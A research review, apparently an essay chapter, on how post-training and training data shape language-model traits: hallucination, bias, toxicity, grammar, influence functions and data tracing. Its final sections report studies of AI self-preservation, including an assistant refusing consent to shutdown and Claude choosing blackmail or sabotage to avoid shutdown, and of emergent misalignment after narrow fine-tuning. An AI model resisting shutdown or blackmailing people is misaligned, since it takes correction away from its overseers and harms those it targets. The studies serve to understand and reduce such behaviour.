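
$$x^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j a_j d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad x^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j a_j d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

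Each feature j has a single strength, a, shared by both models, but a separate direction, d, in each. If its direction in the base model is close to zero, the feature is new in the chat model. According to Laubrock's review, Minder and colleagues (2026) found that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the reserved tokens that mark where a turn begins and ends. These tokens lie between the user's text and the answer, and Laubrock's question was in the same position. Laubrock's main prompts contained no such tokens, so the effect may come from posing the task at that point rather than from the tokens themselves. Most other features seem to be shared. Du and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model could also reconstruct the hidden states of its chat version.

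### Adding 2,000 labels

Why would the same kind of training repair one judgment and damage another? Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model several times on the same 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 added authorship judgments of German news articles. The added labels were either correct or random. These are the resulting d′ values:

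| Test texts | No added labels | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels made the model far better on news and textbook summaries, though other AI models had written the test texts. Adding the same articles with an unrelated question about their subject had no such effect, so the model did not improve merely through practice at judging texts. But correct labels made it worse than guessing on the chat messages. A probe could still separate those messages almost as well as before, so the model had not lost the information.

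This is probably because the features that mark a news article as AI-written are more typical of human messages in chats. Laubrock checked this by training a probe on the original base model's representations of news and applying it to the chats, where it tended to label human messages as AI-written and AI messages as human. The probe's scores for individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers that used only the wording of the same news correlated at 0.32 and 0.43. The fine-tuned models apparently relied on something the base model already represented about news and applied it to chats, where it did not hold.

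This experiment shows that a small amount of data can determine how a model uses the information it represents. It doesn't show that real post-training damages authorship judgments in this way, because the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the decline in the official OLMo 2. The result only partly fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. The model already had the information from pretraining, as the hypothesis predicts, but going from guessing to near-perfect judgments of news is more than learning a format in the ordinary sense.

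### Grammar

Instruction tuning barely changed the average French grammar scores, but those scores do not show whether a model still encodes a rule it fails to apply. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) measured both what models encode and what they apply. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets only the first sentence right. The researchers asked models who leaves in 48 such sentences, in English, Chinese and German, and trained probes to find the right person in the models' hidden states. Guessing would score 0.5.

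| Model | Answers, base | Answers, tuned | Best probe, base | Best probe, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.594 | 0.510 | 0.938 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.708 | 0.771 | 0.986 | 0.958 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.573 | 0.510 | 0.812 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.958 | 0.750 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.562 | 0.469 | 0.604 | 0.667 |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that instruction tuning harms models' use of this information more than their encoding of it. They base this on the smallest Qwen model, whose answer score fell by 14% and probe score by 11%. In percentage points, however, the probe score fell more, by 10 points compared with 8 for the answers. Both Llama models' probe scores fell more than their answer scores by either measure, and the larger Qwen model's answers improved. With only 48 sentences, each is worth about 2 points, so a few different answers could change any general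 pattern in these results.

All eight German sentences of the "promised" type use the same verb, so a probe can learn which person goes with that verb even if the model doesn't represent who leaves. When the researchers tested the probes on verbs left out of their training, only those on the largest model, Qwen3-14B, still did well on this type. That model also provides the best evidence of information that a model encodes but doesn't use, because its probe score was perfect but it picked the right paraphrase for only 58% of the "promised" sentences. However, it got 94% to 96% right when the researchers averaged over both orders of the answer options, so most of the apparent failure may come from the order of the options. The study also has no base version of this model for comparison.

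In the smallest Qwen base model, patching in hidden states from a sentence with the right answer helped most at layers 18 to 20, close to where the probe worked best. In the tuned version, patching helped most at layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer. Tuning may have changed where the model uses the information, though this result comes from one pair of models.

There is less evidence that tuning changes how models handle simpler grammar. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "she speaks", in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They patched individual attention heads, the parallel units that carry out self-attention in each layer, to see which ones restore the right verb ending. The models used similar heads across languages that mark agreement. In five pairs of base and tuned models, tuning did not consistently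 raise or lower this similarity. By contrast, it tended to grow during the pretraining of BLOOM, an early multilingual model.

The researchers infer from this that the circuits for agreement exist in the base model and that tuning does not substantially reorganise them. That is probably right, but they did not directly compare the heads of a base model with those of its tuned version. If tuning had shifted agreement to other heads in the same way in every language, the similarity between languages would not have changed.

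### Toxicity and racial bias

Developers use post-training partly to remove harmful behaviour, but an early study of toxic language suggested that the source of the behaviour remains. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Du and colleagues summarise the finding: the vectors that promote toxic text were still in the model afterwards, but the model had learned offsets, spread over many of its parts, that bypass them.

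Post-training may even make one kind of racial bias worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. They asked each model whether it agreed that "black" goes with words such as "revolver" and "white" with words such as "wallet" (explicit prompts), and had it pair the words itself (implicit prompts). Post-training cut biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% on explicit prompts, but raised them from 64.1% to 91.4% on implicit prompts, where an unbiased model would score about 50%. The drop on explicit prompts may be less impressive than it looks, because a base model that didn't understand the question and answered at random might score close to 50%.

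Sun and colleagues explain the rise by what the model takes "black" and "white" to mean. Post-training teaches a model to be careful about race, but that care has no effect if the model reads the words as colours. To test this, they took the hidden states at "black" and "white" in a smaller Llama 3 and patched them into a question that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Their score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race":

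$$r = \Delta P(\text{color}) - \Delta P(\text{race})$$

The post-trained model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt explicitly identified the words as colours (0.189). The base model scored −0.022, so both meanings remained about equally open. Replacing the hidden states with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the smaller model's biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early layers.

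These experiments support the explanation, but they also raise doubts about whether the 91.4% measures racial bias. As with Bai and colleagues' word lists, the model may be reproducing the figurative meanings of "black". With names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of colour words, the post-trained 70B model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time, so it leaned slightly the other way. Prompts that suggest someone's race without naming it, as in Hofmann and colleagues' dialect tests, are more worrying. If post-trained models fail to represent race there too, their training to be careful might not apply, but Sun and colleagues did not test prompts in dialect.

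## What the training data contributed

Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it shows at which stage of training a trait appeared, but not which texts produced it. To find those texts, researchers have read the training data, traced individual answers back to documents, and retrained models on altered data. Only retraining directly tests whether particular texts cause a trait, but it is also the most expensive method, so these experiments mostly use small models or a short round of extra training.

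### Hallucinations in conversations between people

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined training conversations at a time when most researchers who wanted chatbots to stop making things up were trying to improve the models. It studied three collections, Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, in which crowdworkers chatted with a text at hand that developers expected them to use.

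The study counts a reply as a hallucination if a reader can't fully verify it from the text, even if it is true. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences therefore count too, even when they are ordinary things to say. For example, in one conversation the text was about stories in which time travellers change history, and the crowdworker replied that their favourite version of time travel was in a Harry Potter book.

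Two linguists labelled 200 replies from the training part of each collection. The researchers then trained three models on the conversations, and the same linguists labelled 200 replies from each model. GPT-2 received the text and the conversation with no special treatment. DoHA, built on BART, processed the two separately. CTRL was a version of GPT-2 with added tokens that steered it towards objective statements supported by the text. These are the results for Wizard of Wikipedia, in per cent:

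| Who replied | Fully hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Both together | Supported | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 |

An uncooperative reply agrees with the text but doesn't fit the conversation. The few remaining replies were generic, such as "Sounds good". The other two collections were similar. In one, 66.5% of people's replies and 81.5% of GPT-2's contained hallucinations, and in the other, 63.9% and 79.0% did.

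On Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2 raised the overall hallucination rate from 62.0% to 81.2%, and full hallucination rose by 46.3 percentage points. Dziri and colleagues write that full hallucination increased by 19.2%, but that figure is the rise in the overall rate. People had mostly mixed their own remarks with something from the source text, and GPT-2 often left the text out.

### Copying or amplifying

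Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the hallucinations in their training data. GPT-2 would have hallucinated in about 62% of its replies if it had only matched the rate in the human replies it was trained on. With 200 replies from each model, GPT-2's increase over that rate is too large to be due to chance, but DoHA's increase of 6.5 percentage points could be due to chance.

The human rate is also less certain than the table suggests. Crowdworkers labelled a larger sample of 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found hallucinations in 74.4% of them. GPT-2's rate is only 7 points above that, although the crowdworkers may have applied the definition more strictly than the linguists, who labelled GPT-2's replies.

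Even a model that had learned people's habits perfectly could exceed the human rate because of how it picks its words. The researchers used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6. At each step, the model chooses only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least 60%. Suppose a model has correctly learned that 62% of replies start with "I" and go on to an opinion, while 38% start with a fact. "I" alone covers the 60%, so the model would start every reply with "I". Dziri and colleagues also suspect the sampling, but they conjecture that the supported reply is often the most probable one and that random choice leads the model away from it. They also suspect noise in the training conversations and habits from pretraining on internet text, among other causes. They tested none of these explanations.

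CTRL is the best evidence that the data alone does not determine how often a model hallucinates. It was trained on the same conversations as GPT-2 and hallucinated far less than the people who wrote them. But 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative, often because it copied the text it was given. When a user asked what it thought about cinematography, CTRL repeated the definition it had been given, while GPT-2 generated a reply about having done photography for over 15 years. On the other two collections, CTRL hallucinated about as often as people did.

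GPT-2's reply shows how harmless training data can produce a false statement. Between 51% and 62% of people's hallucinations were personal disclosures. A crowdworker who mentions 15 years of photography may well be telling the truth, but a model that learns to talk this way can't be. However, the audit doesn't prove that GPT-2 learned the habit from these conversations, since people also write about themselves on the web pages it was pretrained on. Similarly, an audit can show that LIGHT and the model trained on LIGHT and Reddit both use male words heavily, but not that the model learned this from LIGHT.

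### Influence functions

The direct way to test whether a training document led to an answer is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues estimated the effect without retraining, in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters.

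Let θ be the model's parameters, N the number of training documents and L(z, θ) the loss on document z, which is lower the better the model predicts it. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. If one document, zₘ, gets a small extra weight ε, the best parameters become

$$\theta^{*}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta)$$

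The influence of the document on a quantity f, such as the log-probability of an answer, is how fast f changes as ε rises from zero:

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^{*})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta^{*})$$

The last factor measures how the document's loss changes with each parameter, and the minus sign is there because training lowers the loss. H measures how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters. Its inverse shrinks any change that would make the model much worse at predicting the other documents. The first factor converts the resulting parameter change into a change in the answer's log-probability. Adding one copy of the document means setting ε to 1/N.

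The formula is easier to follow for a model with one parameter, θ. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and the loss on a number z is (z − θ)²/2. The best θ is the average, 4, and H is 1. For a new number, 10, the gradient of the loss is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence on θ is 6. Adding it once should raise θ by 6/3 = 2, to 6. The average of the four numbers is actually 5.5. The estimate is too high because the formula assumes θ keeps changing at its initial rate. The error shrinks as the data grow. With 1,000 numbers averaging 4, the formula predicts a rise of 0.006, and the true rise is 0.005994.

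In a language model, H has billions of rows and columns, so Grosse and colleagues had to approximate it. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would multiply the answer's probability by e, about 2.7. For the eight answers they plotted from the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Most answers therefore seem to draw on small contributions from a great many documents. Famous passages were an exception. When the model continued the Gettysburg Address, the 100 highest-scoring documents all contained nearly the same passage, which also shows that the method can detect copying.

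In the study's best-known example, a user asks an assistant to consent to being shut down, and it answers that it enjoys living and learning and does not consent. In a model with 810 million parameters, the documents that most influenced this answer only shared strings with it, such as "continue existing". One of these documents was a news report about a coalition government. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential document was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is lonely and wants its crew to stay. Another influential document was about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers conclude that the assistant was imitating such characters rather than planning how to survive, but they regard the evidence as weak, because a planning ability learned from very many documents might not show up in the top few.

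Influence also depended on word order. The researchers invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored made-up training sentences for their influence on it. Reworded sentences stayed influential as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the score fell, and deleting the rest of the sentence didn't lower it further, so all the remaining influence came from the name. By this measure, training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" barely helps a model answer who the first president was. Models therefore learn facts and sentence structure less separately than the usual division into knowledge and grammar suggests. Full training might still connect the two orders in ways that influence functions don't detect.

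Another weakness of the method is that it estimates the effect of slightly adjusting a finished model, which can differ from the effect of retraining it. Grosse and colleagues also searched only part of the pretraining data and none of the post-training data, although a post-trained assistant had written many of the answers. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. One fundamental reason it gives is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

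### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had more success with the method Grosse and colleagues used. They removed the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and trained it again. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This is evidence that the method identifies documents with a causal effect on the model, at least for groups of documents in fine-tuning.

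The researchers then studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 that required simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. For each answer, the researchers ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

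| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model probably scored lower on facts because its questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. Half of the factual questions were ones the model got wrong, so these shares include facts that the models could not recall.

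For reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed how to solve the problem. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. Factual questions mostly had different influential documents from one another.

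This makes sense given what each kind of question requires. A model can't work out the height of Mount Everest from the heights of other mountains, so it needs a document that gives the height. But it can calculate a slope it has never encountered if it has learned the procedure, which many documents teach. This result doesn't settle how models learn grammar, but the same reasoning suggests that rules such as subject-verb agreement don't come from any particular document, because nearly every English document contains examples.

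The main weakness is that the sample of 5 million documents was a small part of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents with worked answers outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain some of the answers, or steps towards them, and these were not influential. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) adds support from actual training, showing that procedures can be useful to a model before it has any facts to apply them to. Models that first trained on abstract, structured data with no facts about the world then learned better from ordinary text, code and mathematics.

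### Matching an answer to its training text

Another approach, which takes much less computation, is to search the training data for the words of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data have all been released. The largest model's data, from pretraining through post-training, contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

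The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so it can look up a phrase without reading all the data. It finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the data and keeps those that are long or contain rare words, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply.

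In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found those exact words on several web pages. In another, a step in the model's solution to a competition mathematics problem appeared word for word in the post-training data. Matches like these suggest where in the training data to look for the source of an answer.

Finding the same text in a training document does not prove that the model learned it there. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat matching documents as causes of a reply. Many people have written that the Space Needle dates from the 1962 fair, and the model would probably produce the same sentence if any one of those pages were missing. It may also have learned the fact mainly from pages with different wording. Common phrases can also match by chance, since a model that has learned English will write many word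 sequences that someone has written before.

Word matching can also miss the real source. Ruis and colleagues often found the answer to an English question in influential documents in Spanish or Portuguese, which share few words with it. The scene with Hal shared little wording with the assistant's refusal to be shut down. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that even small changes to code are a problem. After the researchers renamed a program's identifiers, such as variable names, OLMoTrace was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first for passages of more than 15 tokens. It did better on 7-token passages, which rarely contain a renamed identifier.

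Outsiders can't do this kind of search for most commercial assistants, because the developers keep the training data private. Influence functions also require the model's parameters. Grosse and colleagues could trace answers in Anthropic's models because they had access to both, and Ruis and colleagues had similar access at Cohere. Other researchers can't check which documents those studies missed. They can study open models such as OLMo instead, but a trait may have a different source in a model trained on different data.

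### Teaching a model new facts

Training on altered data avoids many of these problems. Researchers decide what differs between two versions of the data, so they can attribute differences between the resulting models to that change. Saleh and colleagues ran this kind of experiment by shuffling conversations, and Laubrock did so by adding 2,000 labels.

Developers have long suspected that teaching a model new facts in post-training encourages it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the base model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts,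 and tested it on questions about other facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when performance peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and answered fewer test questions correctly. With half of the facts unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8%. The researchers summarised the pattern in a linear equation:

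$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

|D| is the size of the training set, and the two N's are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the observed fall. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question, so learning where one place is located could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

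Training only on unknown facts had the most striking effect. On questions the base model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 passes. Long training alone did not cause this drop, because accuracy on these questions was still 98.4% after 50 passes when the training set contained only facts the model reliably got right.

Gekhman and colleagues interpret the wrong answers as hallucinations. The model may have learned to answer without relying on what it already knew, or it may have lost access to old facts while learning new ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show which happened. A later study reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests a third possibility, that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant.

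Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" largely prevented the damage. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions when training stopped early and 55.6% after 50 passes, and 61.8% of those answers were right both times. After 50 passes, it therefore got 34% of all questions right and 21% wrong, compared with 39% and 61% for the model trained on the real answers. A simple choice about the training data can thus affect whether a model guesses or declines to answer, a behaviour that varied widely between the commercial assistants.

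The study also supports only part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The model learned new facts slowly, which supports the view that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining. But training on facts the model got right only some of the time gave better results than training on facts it always got right (43.6% compared with 40.5%). The choice of facts therefore affected how well the model used its existing knowledge, not just the format of its answers. The researchers tested only one model on short factual answers and did not test conversations.

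The form of the training text may matter as well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) taught Claude models about their constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Documents that resembled pretraining text led to better recall and fewer hallucinations than the same content rewritten as chats. The researchers suggest that a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach the model that the assistant makes things up. They did not test this directly, but it fits what happened to PaLM 2.

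### Adding toxic text to pretraining

Developers usually filter toxic text out of pretraining data, on the assumption that models imitate the text they are trained on. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering makes the finished model less toxic. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on the same amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

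Their reasoning starts from the directions in which a model represents concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions in its hidden states, so some directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

Each v is a direction of length 1, so E is 0 if the concept has a direction to itself and 1 if it shares one completely. In tiny transformers trained on artificial sequences, a pattern that was rare in the data was more entangled than the others. It became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may likewise overlap with those of harmless concepts, and steering against it would damage them too.

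Adding 4chan posts to the training data made it slightly easier for probes to detect toxicity in OLMo's internal states. The researchers then applied several methods for reducing toxic output and used an automatic classifier to score the results from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are two sets of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text.

| Method | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
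|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |

Without any of these methods, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean data, but with any of them it was less toxic. The benefit was largest at around 10% 4chan data and shrank at higher proportions.

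Strong steering gave the best scores, but it nearly doubled the perplexity of the model trained on 4chan, so its text was probably much worse. Direct preference optimization is more relevant to real assistants. It more than halved the score on RealToxicityPrompts compared with the clean model, with almost no increase in perplexity. Supervised fine-tuning made little difference.

These results are not yet a good reason for developers to stop filtering. The models were very small, and the versions with 4chan posts had trained on more text. Training a version on the same amount of extra harmless text would show how much of the benefit came from the toxicity. The scores measure abusive language, not stereotypes. The base model is also clearly worse, which matters if a developer releases it or someone undoes the post-training. Still, the experiment shows that a model's final toxicity doesn't simply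 rise with the amount of toxic text in its data. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that preference training bypasses toxic behaviour without removing its source, since a model may need a clear representation of toxicity to avoid it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one narrow subject can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning an assistant on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored" (recounted in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). The code had nothing to do with boredom, so a search for matching text would not have found the cause.

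Zhang and colleagues repeated this with answers to chemistry questions written by people. They trained one model on the answers that readers had rated highest and another on those rated lowest. Both models became more harmful on unrelated questions, the second more so. The effect of the highly rated answers is hard to explain as imitation of bad advice. Part of the harm may occur because training a model on any new data weakens its earlier safety training.

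The base model seems to contribute as well. On two large sets of test questions, the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers correlated at about 0.3 with that of the base model's answers to the same questions. The researchers could also use the models' internal states before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get harmful answers. The new data may therefore bring out tendencies from pretraining as well as add new ones.

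Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from choosing blackmail, sabotage or false accusations in fictional scenarios where these would help it reach a goal or avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this only reduced the rate of harmful choices from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

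Chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice worked even better. Three million tokens of these chats had the same effect as 85 million tokens of the scenarios, although the assistant never faced a temptation itself. The model trained on the advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial, since the rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution.

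Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude learned to blackmail in pretraining, mostly from science fiction, and that its safety training had not covered situations where it acts on its own. Their evidence is that Claude blackmailed more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. This shows that stories can change the behaviour, but not that they caused it. Grosse and colleagues' finding about the Hal scene, reached by a different method, also points to science fiction. To confirm that science fiction is the cause, someone would have to pretrain a model without such stories and see whether it still chooses blackmail.

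Even that experiment's result might not hold for other models. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. The effect of a training text can therefore depend on what the model was trained on before it, and scoring each document's influence separately would miss this.
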